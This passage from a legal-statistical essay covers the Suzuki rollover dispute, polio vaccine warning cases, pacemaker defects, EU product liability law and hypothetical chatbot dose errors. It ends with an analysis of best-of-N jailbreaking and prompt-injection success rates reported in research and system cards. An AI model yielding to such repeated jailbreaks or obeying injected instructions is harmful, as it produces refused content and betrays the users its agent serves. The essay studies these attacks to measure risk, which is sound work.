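NHTSA also criticised the test itself, because the result depended on the driver's skill and other testers might not be able to repeat it. The agency thought that "probably any light utility vehicle could be made to roll over" in the same way. In a brief supporting Suzuki, the Washington Legal Foundation named a Mercedes, a Volkswagen, a Renault and a Toyota that had reportedly rolled in similar manoeuvres.

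The criticism about drivers was fair, because on the modified course in April Fred Wood needed 15 runs to tip the Samurai and Small needed two. But the agency had not done its own rollover tests on the car, and its guess about "any" vehicle looks doubtful given the later record of 136 vehicles. In 2000 Congress ordered NHTSA to develop a rollover test that involved driving. The agency considered Consumers Union's double lane change but chose manoeuvres with fewer turns of the wheel.

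### Eight years in court

Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine wrote in its sixtieth-anniversary issue that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". It had not sued over the original article. Its claim was product disparagement, which concerns false statements that damage a product's reputation. Suzuki had to prove "actual malice", meaning that Consumers Union knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. The proof had to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the preponderance of the evidence required in most civil cases.

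The district court ruled for Consumers Union without a trial, but the Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Tashima wrote that a jury could reasonably conclude that the group had set out to get a particular result. He pointed to the timing of the change, the repeated runs, the remarks on tape, and the group's need for money after it bought a new headquarters. At that stage the judges had to draw reasonable inferences in Suzuki's favour. Tashima did not find that Consumers Union had rigged the test, and he accepted that the evidence could also show it had acted in good faith.

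Judge Graber agreed to a trial over only two statements, including the claim that the car "easily" rolls over. She thought a jury could find that the Samurai "had to be coaxed". Judge Ferguson, dissenting, thought that if four tip-ups on an altered course did not amount to "easily", the magazine had at worst chosen the wrong word.

Consumers Union asked the full court to rehear the case and lost by 12 votes to 11. Judge Kozinski, writing for the eleven, stressed that the article had told readers about the clean runs and the new course. He compared the change of course to a test of clothes dryers. Suppose a tester hears that one brand sometimes catches fire, finds nothing wrong with standard loads and then tries more flammable fabrics that people have begun to buy. If only that brand catches fire, the new test is not a fraud, as long as it reflects conditions that consumers might face.

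Kozinski was right that disclosure is a strong answer to a charge of lying, but in the passages he quoted, the magazine gave speeds and cone distances without run counts. The closest it came was reporting that all went well for "several runs" before Pittle's mistake. A reader could not have known that Wood had driven the Samurai 14 times on the modified course before it tipped.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the two sides settled in July 2004. In their joint statement, published in The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004), Consumers Union conceded that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily". It said it had meant that the Samurai rolled over easily only in the severe turns of the modified course, not in routine driving. Suzuki dropped the suit without receiving any money and recognised the group's "stated commitment" to objective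 testing. Both agreed not to use the dispute in advertising or fundraising. Consumers Union retracted nothing, and the two sides still disagreed about whether the test was valid.

The case did not decide whether the Samurai was defective. Even if Suzuki had won at trial, the verdict would have concerned what Consumers Union knew when it published. The Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki to Get Trial on SUV Claims* reports that in a similar suit by Isuzu, a jury found that the magazine had published false information about the Trooper but rejected the claim because Isuzu had not proved actual malice.

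Injured people sued Suzuki over the Samurai's design, with mixed results. Kathryn Rodriguez, who was paralysed in a rollover, won two jury verdicts, one for $36.9 million, but appeal courts overturned both before the case settled. According to Suzuki's statement in The Auto Channel's *Appellate Court Overturns Jury Verdict Against Suzuki* (1999), the trial judge's errors included keeping NHTSA's criticism of the Consumers Union test from the jury. Fisk reports in *Lawyer Suzelle M. Smith Acts as Samurai Warrior* that Suzuki's lawyer proved in a Georgia case that the car had not caused the tragedy.

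### "Can tip" and "easily tips"

A single real tip-up proves that a car can tip, no matter how many clean runs came first or whether the tester was hoping for it. To show that a car tips *easily*, a tester needs to know how often it tips, in what kind of turn, and how other cars do in the same turn.

The Samurai tipped once in 47 runs on the standard course and four times in 24 on the modified one. Stopping after each tip-up makes the second rate somewhat too high, but the difference is still large. "Easily" fairly describes the modified course's rate of one run in six but not the standard course's one in 47, and the anniversary issue did not specify which course it meant. The 37 runs that professionals completed without a tip-up don't prove that the car was safe. By the rule of three, a car that tipped on 8% of runs would still get through 37 runs without tipping about one time in twenty.

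Kozinski answered Graber by arguing that "easily" is a relative word. All vehicles take some effort to roll over, just as a "terrible" professional basketball player is terrible only by the standards of other professionals. This reading is sensible, but it makes the other cars' runs as important as the Samurai's. Even if the Trooper had been as likely to tip as the Samurai, at one run in six, it would have had a 48% chance of getting through four runs without tipping. Suzuki pointed out that the Trooper hit cones on three of those four runs. Consumers Union replied that a car that slides into cones is usually easier to control than one on two wheels. That is a good reason to count the two failures separately, but four runs are still too few to compare how readily the cars tip.

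Moving the cones was a reasonable way to look for a weakness, especially after an unplanned tip-up. After the change, the runs measured how the car behaved in a sharper swerve, but they could not show how often drivers would need to swerve that sharply. At the press conference, Pittle called the modified course "benign" and said it required "very limited steering inputs". He later conceded that this description was "not accurate". Misdescribing the course was a more serious fault than changing it, because it presented a severe test as an ordinary one.

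### A chatbot that "gives" dangerous doses

The verb "gives" can mislead in the same way as "easily". A headline that a chatbot "gives dangerous doses" is literally true if the chatbot did so once in a million attempts, but most readers would assume it does so regularly.

Suppose a tester asks the plain dose question 37 times and gets 37 safe answers. The tester then adds the patient's weight in pounds and a second medicine, and one reply in five is dangerous. The tester has found a real weakness that the maker should want to know about. But the one-in-five rate applies only to the new prompt, so its importance depends on how many patients write something similar.

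Suppose users ask 50 million dose questions a year. If one in 1,000 resembles the new prompt, the chatbot will give about 10,000 dangerous replies to those questions. That is twice as many as it gives to all the plain questions, where one reply in 10,000 is dangerous. If only one question in a million resembles the new prompt, the total is about ten, even though the test results are the same.

A careful report would therefore give both prompts in full, the number of attempts at each, and the reason for changing the first. To claim that the chatbot is worse than its competitors, the tester would also have to try each prompt on them as many times as on the chatbot.

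## Polio vaccine and pacemakers: rare harms across many users

Suzuki and Consumers Union disagreed about how easily a car tipped over. In the American polio vaccine cases, both sides accepted that the vaccine could very rarely cause polio, but they disagreed about whether its maker still had to warn people.

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took a dose of oral polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he showed symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist gave out the vaccine, as Judge Merrill recounted in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968). The manufacturer, Wyeth, had packed a leaflet describing the risk with each bottle of 100 doses, but the pharmacist did not read it. Regional newspapers told readers that the vaccine was safe for everyone.

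The vaccine contained live virus, weakened so that it would immunize people without making them ill. Researchers had tested it on between 700,000 and a million people before the U.S. government licensed it, and the danger became apparent only afterwards. That is not surprising, because if a vaccine causes one case of polio per million doses, there is a 37% chance that a trial of a million people will include no cases.

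In September 1962, four months after Wyeth received its licence for the type of vaccine Davis took, the Surgeon General's advisers estimated its risk at less than one case per million doses. The risk was higher for adults and almost nonexistent for children, so they advised against giving this type to most adults in mass campaigns. The organisers of the clinic Davis attended postponed the clinic until the spring but still invited adults.

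### Why one in a million was not too small

Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million could not be unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit rejected this "purely statistical" approach. Judge Merrill accepted that some risks are too trifling to mention, but wrote that a maker must warn when the severity and likelihood of the harm, weighed against the benefit, call for "a true choice judgment".

Paralysis is a severe harm, and Davis had little to gain from the vaccine. Officials had forecast 0.9 cases of natural polio per million people over 20 in 1962, compared with 7.6 per million younger people. Merrill concluded that Davis was about as likely to catch polio from the vaccine as without it.

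The economist David Friedman, in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, objects that the court compared the risk of one vaccination with the risk of catching polio naturally in one year, although vaccination protects for life. If the natural rate had stayed at 0.9 per million a year, Davis would have faced a total risk of about 36 per million over forty years.

Friedman is right that one year was too short a period, but assuming a constant rate overstates the risk because polio was disappearing. If the adult rate had halved every year from 1962, Davis's lifetime risk would have been about 1.8 per million. By 1970 the whole country had 33 cases, or one for every six million people. Davis probably had something to gain from the vaccine, though much less than a child did. The court's mistake does little to weaken the case for a warning, since Davis could not weigh the risks without knowing about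 them.

### Dangerous but not badly designed

Merrill did not criticize the vaccine itself. Wyeth had prepared and tested it scrupulously, and the batch was exactly what the company had intended to make. The court relied on comment k of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the predecessor of the Restatement that Henderson and Twerski drafted. Comment k covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe but which are still worth having. Its example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could do serious harm but protected people from a disease that was always fatal. Such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning.

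The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, explained the distinction more fully in 1974. In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave Wyeth's vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes. About two weeks later Anita developed polio, which paralysed her legs and damaged her left arm. The nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet but, following the clinic's usual practice, did not tell Anita's mother about the risk. A jury awarded $200,000.

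In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Judge Wisdom first found that the vaccine was not too dangerous to sell, because polio was a terrible disease and the vaccine hardly ever caused it. He then found that Wyeth had sold it in a way that left people in unreasonable danger, because no warning reached the family. On this reasoning, the missing warning was the defect, even though nothing was wrong with the vaccine itself.

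Wisdom called the risk "statistically miniscule" but gave no figure per dose. The jurors had to decide whether there was a medically recognizable risk, not how large it was. Other figures from the period suggest that it was smaller than the limit in *Davis*. In *Vaccines and Product Liability*, the law professor Edmund Kitch quotes a 1974 leaflet from another manufacturer reporting about 30 cases in 147 million doses, or one in 4.9 million. *Apportioning Liability in Mass Inoculations*, a law review note written after the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, cites Senate testimony that put the risk at one in ten million recipients.

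Wisdom suggested that vaccine makers could recover the cost of these rare injuries through their prices. If each case cost $200,000, a rate of one case in 4.9 million doses would add about four cents to the price of a dose. A rate of one case per million would add 20 cents, a large increase on the 25 cents that Davis paid.

### Getting the warning to the patient

A company that sells a prescription drug can usually meet its duty by warning the doctor, who weighs the drug's risks for each patient. Neither Davis nor Anita had a doctor to do this. Both courts therefore required Wyeth either to warn the recipients or to make sure somebody else did.

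The requirement was fair in *Davis*, because a Wyeth salesman helped run the campaign and knew it gave no warning. It was harsher in *Reyes*, where Wyeth had only shipped vaccine to the state health department. Judge Wisdom thought the company must have known how such clinics worked. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) objects that he never explained how Wyeth could warn patients at distant clinics, or why it could not trust the health department to do its job.

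A company that runs its own chatbot could not easily make the same complaint, because it controls the screen where every answer appears. It would have a better argument if it supplied the model to a hospital whose pharmacists checked each dose before a patient saw it. The pharmacists would then have much the same role as the prescribing doctor, and warning the hospital might be enough.

### Would a warning have changed anything?

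An injured person must also show that the missing warning made a difference. Wisdom presumed that Anita's parents would have read a warning and acted on it unless Wyeth offered evidence to the contrary. They might have asked for the older, injected Salk vaccine, which contained killed virus. Some local paediatricians had begun giving babies that vaccine before giving them the oral one.

Marc Franklin and Joseph Mais, two critics quoted by the National Research Council, pointed out that nobody made Salk vaccine in the United States between 1968 and 1975. Anita's area also had a polio outbreak, and doctors preferred the oral vaccine when people needed protection quickly, so a well-informed parent would probably have accepted the drops. In another vaccine case from an epidemic, Oklahoma's supreme court required the plaintiff to prove that he would have refused the vaccine had he known the risk.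 That seems a better rule when refusing would have been so dangerous, although Wisdom had a point that a parent's testimony about what she would have done is bound to be speculative and self-serving.

Kitch feared that *Reyes* would in practice make manufacturers pay for any illness a jury blamed on a vaccine, whatever warning they gave. He cited a Kansas jury that awarded $10 million in 1984 after hearing that the country should have used Salk vaccine instead. Kitch estimated that switching to Salk vaccine would increase polio cases in the United States from about thirty a year to several thousand. He disclosed that his father and brother were partners in the firm that defended the manufacturer. The Kansas Supreme Court overturned the award in 1986.

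The United States switched to killed-virus vaccine in 2000. By then natural polio had disappeared from the country, so the oral vaccine no longer provided much protection to justify its small risk. A failure rate that was once acceptable can become unacceptable when the alternative improves, even if the rate stays the same.

People can be compensated for rare injuries without suing the manufacturer. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of swine flu vaccine, so Congress made the federal government the defendant in the makers' place. Nearly 45 million people received the vaccine. According to Kitch, researchers linked it to fewer than 250 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, or fewer than six cases per million people vaccinated. But the government eventually paid more than $72 million to settle over 750 claims. Congress later passed a law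 creating a compensation programme for injuries from childhood vaccines. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled six to two that this law also prevents people from suing vaccine makers over design defects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*.

### Rare allergies

The law has often treated rare allergies differently. Under comment j of the 1965 Restatement, a seller must warn about an ingredient to which "a substantial number of the population are allergic" if consumers would not know of the danger or would not expect the ingredient. Some Texas decisions seemed to excuse a manufacturer whose product harmed only a tiny number of unusually sensitive people. Wyeth did not rely on these decisions, but Wisdom raised them because they were an obvious problem for Anita's case.

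Wisdom answered that a warning is little use to people who do not know they have an allergy, since they will assume it applies to somebody else. The polio risk seemed to arise because the weakened virus occasionally regained its strength, so everyone without natural immunity faced the same risk. According to the opinion's appendix, more than 80% of people were naturally immune. That left up to a fifth of the population at risk, which was a substantial number of people even though hardly any of them would fall ill.

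Wisdom therefore counted the people exposed to the risk, while the courts in the allergy cases counted the people likely to be injured. The distinction is not entirely clear, because a person who doesn't know she has an allergy can't tell herself apart from anyone else. To her, a one-in-a-million chance of a reaction seems the same as a one-in-a-million chance of polio. Kitch also pointed out that nobody understood how the vaccine caused polio, and that its victims might have had some hidden susceptibility, which would make the vaccine cases a kind of allergy case.

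Courts had also begun to relax the requirement that a minimum number of users be allergic to a product. Merrill cited *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), which involved a deodorant that endangered only a minuscule share of its users. A federal appeals court held that a maker might still have to warn the few people it knew could not use the product without serious injury. It makes more sense to consider how bad the harm is and whether a warning would help people avoid it than to require a minimum number of victims.

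A chatbot's errors can follow either pattern. If everyone types the same dose question and the error comes from random sampling, every user runs the same one-in-10,000 risk, as Wisdom believed vaccine recipients did. If the error occurs mainly when people mention a second medicine, the danger falls on a small group, as it does with an allergy. But those people know which medicines they take, so a specific warning would help them. A warning would be less useful to someone whose wording happened to trigger the error, because she could not know that it put her at risk.

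### A shattering sunroof

A rare danger can matter even to buyers it never injures. In *Beaty v. Ford Motor Co.* (2021), the owners of a Ford sued under Washington State's consumer-protection law after the car's glass sunroof suddenly shattered. They argued that Ford should have told buyers about the risk. Ford replied that the risk was too small to matter to buyers. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue, leaving a jury to decide whether a reasonable buyer would consider even a very low risk important.

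Whether a rare fault is worth disclosing depends partly on how serious it is. A buyer might reasonably ignore a one-in-10,000 chance that a car radio will stop working but want to know about the same chance that glass will fall on the driver while the car is moving at high speed. Similarly, a chatbot user might ignore a small chance that it will misspell a name but want to know about the same chance that it will recommend a dangerous dose of a drug.

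### What the dose chatbot's maker should tell users

In the earlier filter example, 50 million dose questions a year led to 50 injuries, or one per million questions. That is about the upper limit of the risk in *Davis*. A maker that knew about the error could not safely rely on the low odds to justify keeping quiet.

The patient also has an easier choice than Davis had. He could avoid the vaccine's risk only by giving up its protection, while she can keep using the chatbot and take a few seconds to check the dose on the packet. A warning is therefore more likely to help her than one would have been to help Anita's parents during an outbreak.

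A company can owe its users a warning even if it has no duty to redesign its product. In the filter example, the filter cost the small company far more than the harm it would prevent, but adding a one-sentence warning to its dose answers would cost almost nothing. If the warning persuaded one user in five to check the packet, it would prevent about $2,000 of the expected $10,000 annual loss.

The same warning would not excuse the large company for leaving out the filter. On these figures, a warning would prevent ten of its 50 annual injuries, while the filter would prevent 45. Under the newer Restatement's comments, a warning is also not a substitute for a reasonably safe design.

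Courts also consider how a warning is worded. In *Petty v. United States* (1984), which Kitch describes, swine flu vaccine recipients had seen a form saying that severe or fatal reactions were possible, as with any drug. An appeals court found the form inadequate because it did not mention serum sickness, the illness the plaintiff said the vaccine had caused. In *Givens v. Lederle* (1977), a mother had apparently caught polio from her vaccinated child. According to the National Research Council, the child's doctor understood the risk to be at most one in three million but found the manufacturer's leaflet too "nebulous" to pass on. The court upheld a verdict that the warning was inadequate.

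A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" has the same weakness as the swine flu form. A company would help users more by telling them that the chatbot has occasionally given dangerously high doses and that they should check the packet. But warnings can only be so specific. Judge Bright, dissenting in *Petty*, feared that strict warning requirements would make mass vaccination impossible. A chatbot can be wrong about almost anything, and users would soon stop reading a list of all its known errors. Showing the dose warning only beside answers about doses would avoid most of this problem.

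Merrill's opinion also helps show when the duty begins. Wyeth had to warn people once the danger became apparent, although the Surgeon General's advisers could only approximate the rate and nobody could tell which adults were at risk. One dangerous reply, sent to the maker by a tester with the exact prompt and settings, does not establish a failure rate, but it may be enough to require the maker to investigate and, if it can confirm the error, to warn users. A maker also cannot protect itself by never testing, because comment j covers dangers that a seller should have discovered through reasonable skill and foresight.

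### Pacemakers that might fail

In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik v. AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union (EU) had to decide whether a product could be defective when nobody knew if it had a fault. Two German health insurers had sued over implanted heart devices, including pacemakers, which send electrical pulses to keep the heart beating regularly. In 2005 the seller told doctors that a part sealing the pacemakers could slowly deteriorate, draining the battery and stopping the pulses without warning. The German courts heard estimates that the risk of failure was 17 to 20 times the normal level.

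Surgeons replaced two patients' pacemakers as a precaution. Nobody examined the old devices before they were discarded, so nobody could prove that either had been faulty. The other insurer's case concerned a defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. A magnetic switch in that model could stick and stop the device from working.

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive treated a product as defective if it did not provide the safety that people were entitled to expect. The court held that if devices in the same group or production series had a potential defect, a national court could classify any one of them as defective without proof that it had the fault. The manufacturer could also be liable for the cost of a necessary operation to replace it. In the defibrillator case, the German courts had to decide whether doctors could have removed the danger just by switching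 off the magnetic function.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 normal pacemakers fails during a certain period, compared with 20 in 1,000 in the suspect group. About 980 of every 1,000 pacemakers in that group will not fail in that period, but under the ruling a court could call all 1,000 defective. The patients cannot find out which devices are sound without surgery, and they were entitled to expect a much safer device.

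The judges relied heavily on what the devices were for, pointing to the patients' particular vulnerability and the abnormal harm a failure could cause. They limited their answer to products "such as" pacemakers and defibrillators. Their reasoning would be much weaker for a batch of kettles with a slightly raised failure rate, because owners could inspect or return them. A chatbot that answers general questions is closer to the kettles in this respect, while a program that sets insulin doses automatically is closer to the pacemakers, because a patient may depend on it hour by hour and have no chance to check its figures.

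Deciding which products belong to the same series is easier for language models than for pacemakers. Pacemakers from one production line can differ physically, so the court had to decide whether a suspected defect in the group was enough to treat a single device as defective. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if their settings and instructions also match, a defect in one copy is present in all of them.

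But a model is not defective just because every user gets the same weights. The pacemakers failed at an abnormal rate, and a patient who sued over a chatbot would still need a baseline to compare its rate of harmful answers with. She would also need to have suffered harm. The pacemaker patients had undergone surgery even if their own devices were sound, whereas someone whom a defective chatbot told to take a safe dose has usually lost nothing.

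### The EU's new directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 law, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their national laws. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A model released earlier stays under the old rules unless its maker later modifies it substantially, for example through an update.

The directive expressly defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Its recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret it, include AI systems but exclude information, such as the text of an e-book. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

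A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information. The comparison with a newspaper is not very convincing, because a newspaper only carries advice that somebody else wrote, while a chatbot's software produces the dose itself. A fault in how software works seems much closer to what the directive is meant to cover. But the boundary is uncertain enough that national courts may ask the Court of Justice to settle it.

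Under Article 7, a product must still provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and now also the safety the law requires. Courts must consider the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. If the maker keeps control of the product, courts can also consider its safety up to the time that control ends, which suits a chatbot that its maker can change every week.

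A warning may protect the maker less than it would under comment k. Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. If a cheap filter would have stopped most dangerous doses, telling patients to check the packet would probably not be enough.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. For the dose chatbot, this might include the maker's own test results, reports from other users and records of what it changed. The maker can also request evidence if it shows that it needs the evidence to answer the claim, so a tester's client might have to reveal the 9,999 harmless replies as well as the dangerous one.

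The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 requires courts to make certain presumptions in the claimant's favour:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to provide | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective |
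| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product is defective |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| The claimant faces excessive technical difficulty but shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these the claimant could not fully prove |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A patient with a transcript might argue that a chatbot obviously malfunctions when it answers a plain question with a tenfold overdose. The maker would probably answer that occasional errors are normal for this kind of software, and the dispute would again be about what people are entitled to expect. A patient without a transcript could use the last presumption, but the failure rate the tester found might not be enough to show that the chatbot probably caused her overdose, for the same reasons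 as in the bus cases.

The recitals also adopt the approach in *Boston Scientific*. A court may find a product defective without proof of an actual defect if it belongs to the same production series as one "already proven to be defective". The passage gives life-sustaining medical devices as its example of products that people expect to be especially safe, so it is unclear how far the approach extends to ordinary software.

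Even if it applies to chatbots, one dangerous reply among 10,000 would not prove that the series was defective. Someone would first have to persuade a court that the failure rate was unacceptable. Other injured users of the same version could then rely on that finding and focus on showing what the chatbot told them and what harm that caused. If the maker had changed the model between the two injuries, or another company had given it different instructions, the later claimant would need new samples to show that the dangerous doses still occurred.

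## Best-of-N jailbreaking: how success grows with attempts

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends many variations of one request and needs only one of them to work. Unlike Glynn Davis, who took one dose of vaccine and hoped it would not harm him, the attacker wants the harmful output and can keep asking until it appears.

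In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) made up to 10,000 varied attempts per harmful request. At least one attempt succeeded for 89% of the requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of those to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method also worked on models that take images or audio. Much newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024, so these percentages don't show how vulnerable current products are. How success grew with the number of attempts is of more lasting interest, because much of that growth follows from arithmetic.

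Best-of-N jailbreaking varied the prompts at random rather than adapting them after each refusal. Each request therefore had a definite chance of success per attempt, but only for prompts varied in this way.

### What an 80% success rate means

The attack success rate at N is the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. A request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts counts the same as one that succeeds 9,000 times.

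Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, and each attempt at any of them has a 1 in 6,250 chance of producing a harmful output. After 10,000 attempts at each request, about 80 of the 100 will have succeeded at least once, but only about 160 of the million outputs will be harmful.

Now suppose that on a second model, 80 of the requests succeed one time in ten and the other 20 never succeed.

| | First model | Second model |
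|---|---|---|
| Requests that succeed within 10,000 attempts | 80% | 80% |
| Requests that succeed on the first attempt | 0.016% | 8% |
| Harmful outputs per million | 160 | 80,000 |

A headline that attackers "broke 80% of requests" would be true of both models, although the second produces harmful outputs 500 times as often. A lawyer who takes 80% to be the share of outputs that are harmful would overstate the first model's failure rate by a factor of about 5,000.

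Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that Hughes and colleagues estimated their success rates from runs that ended at the first success. Stopping there distorts estimates of how often attempts at each request succeed, as it did in the dose tests, but it does not bias the attack success rate at N, because further attempts cannot change whether a request has succeeded.

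The requests were also chosen because a model should refuse them. Harm in an ordinary deployment depends on what users ask, so forecasting it requires different methods.

### Why the average rises slowly

Repeating a single request quickly raises the chance of at least one success, because the chance that all *k* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)^*k*, falls exponentially as *k* grows. If the success rate per attempt, *p*, is one in 1,000, the chance that they all fail is 37% after 1,000 attempts, 14% after 2,000 and 0.005% after 10,000.

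Averages over many requests behave differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the jailbreaking data for 159 requests. Each request followed the exponential pattern, but for most models the average success rate followed a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ *a* *k*^(−*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on the model. Once most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that have not. At a 95% success rate, for example, it is 0.051. If *b* is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the left side.

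An example with two requests shows why success grows slowly with more attempts. Suppose the first succeeds once in ten attempts and the second once in 10,000.

| Attempts at each request | First request | Second request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 0.1% | 32.6% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63.2% | 81.6% |

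The average success rate rises quickly as the first request starts to succeed, then stays nearly flat until the second does too. With many more requests, whose success rates per attempt might be one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, these steps merge into a long, gradual rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove exactly when the climb is a power law. Suppose that near zero, the density of single-attempt success rates across requests is close to *C* *p*^(*b* − 1), for some positive constants *C* and *b*. Then for large *k*:

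−log(average success rate) ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*^(−*b*)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. The paper also proves the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent *b* can arise only if the density has this shape near zero.

When *b* = 1, the success rates are spread evenly between zero and one, and the average chance of continued failure is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from zero to one, which equals 1/(*k* + 1). After nine attempts, 10% of requests have still not succeeded. This falls to 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. When *b* is below one, more of the requests have success rates close to zero, which statisticians call a heavy tail, and the average chance of success rises even more slowly.

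Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was the exception. Its average success rate rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, leaving no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise. No list of 159 requests can follow a power law forever. If all of them can succeed, the most resistant one eventually determines the average, and its chance of continued failure falls exponentially. For the other models, the experiment ended before the average reached that point.

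The average is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate for any one request. In the two-request example, the average after 1,000 attempts is 55%, but one request has almost certainly succeeded and the other probably hasn't. A court deciding how easily an attacker could have obtained particular instructions needs the success rate for requesting those instructions.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

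Making 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from a smaller test. Putting each request's measured success rate into the formula for repeated attempts can underestimate the risk when a request never succeeds in the smaller test. A request with a true success rate of one in 500 has an 82% chance of failing in all of its first 100 attempts. The tester would then record a rate of zero and predict that it will never succeed, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

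Feng and colleagues avoid this with a method called SABER. It assumes that the success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The tester chooses the α and β that best fit the counts of successes, including the zeros. For large N, the predicted attack success rate is:

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

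The version that performed best in most of their tests starts from the success rate at the number of attempts actually made, *n*:

predicted rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n*/N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The formula predicts 84% at 1,000 attempts and 94% at 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges that decided whether a reply was harmful. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one test against GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, SABER predicted a success rate of 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%, while the true rate was 92.6%.

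A tenfold extrapolation with errors this small is respectable evidence. Predicting success at a million attempts from data on 100 would be much riskier, because the answer would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve near zero, where the test has the least data. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted numbers apply to one set of requests and one method of attack, and may change if either does.

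Their results also show that the number of attempts needed depends on the attack method and the judge used to score the outputs, as well as on the model, which matters to anyone who wants to use such a figure in court. Against one Llama model, the same attack had a success rate of 97.6% at 1,000 attempts when scored by one judge and 88.0% when scored by the other. The attack method mattered even more. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method succeeded on 84% of requests within 20 attempts, while another had reached only 75% after 1,000.

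The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts, N, increases. One method was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The same could happen with two chatbots, so a party arguing that a competitor's product is safer should compare them at several values of N.

### What laboratories report in 2026

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and the tests run on it. The success rates they give by number of attempts now mostly concern prompt injection, a different attack from the one Hughes and colleagues studied. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, hoping that someone else's AI agent will read and obey it.

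Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results from the security firm Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table gives the chance that an attacker finds an attack that works.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
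| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

According to the card, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result among other companies' models, 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But as an agent it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models tested, so resistance to one kind of attack does not guarantee resistance to another.

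In earlier Gray Swan tests, the attack success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rate at 100 would have been 99%. The gap suggests that some targets were much harder than others, as in the work of Schaeffer and colleagues. By April 2026, the rate for Claude Mythos Preview was still near zero at 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the model's card.

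TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced the old test because Claude models had almost reached its limit. The newer test shows how much a result depends on the choice of attacks. In August, when it had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, attackers' success rate against Opus 5 with 15 attempts was 2.0%. In September, after the test had grown and some of its conditions had changed, it was 4.8%.

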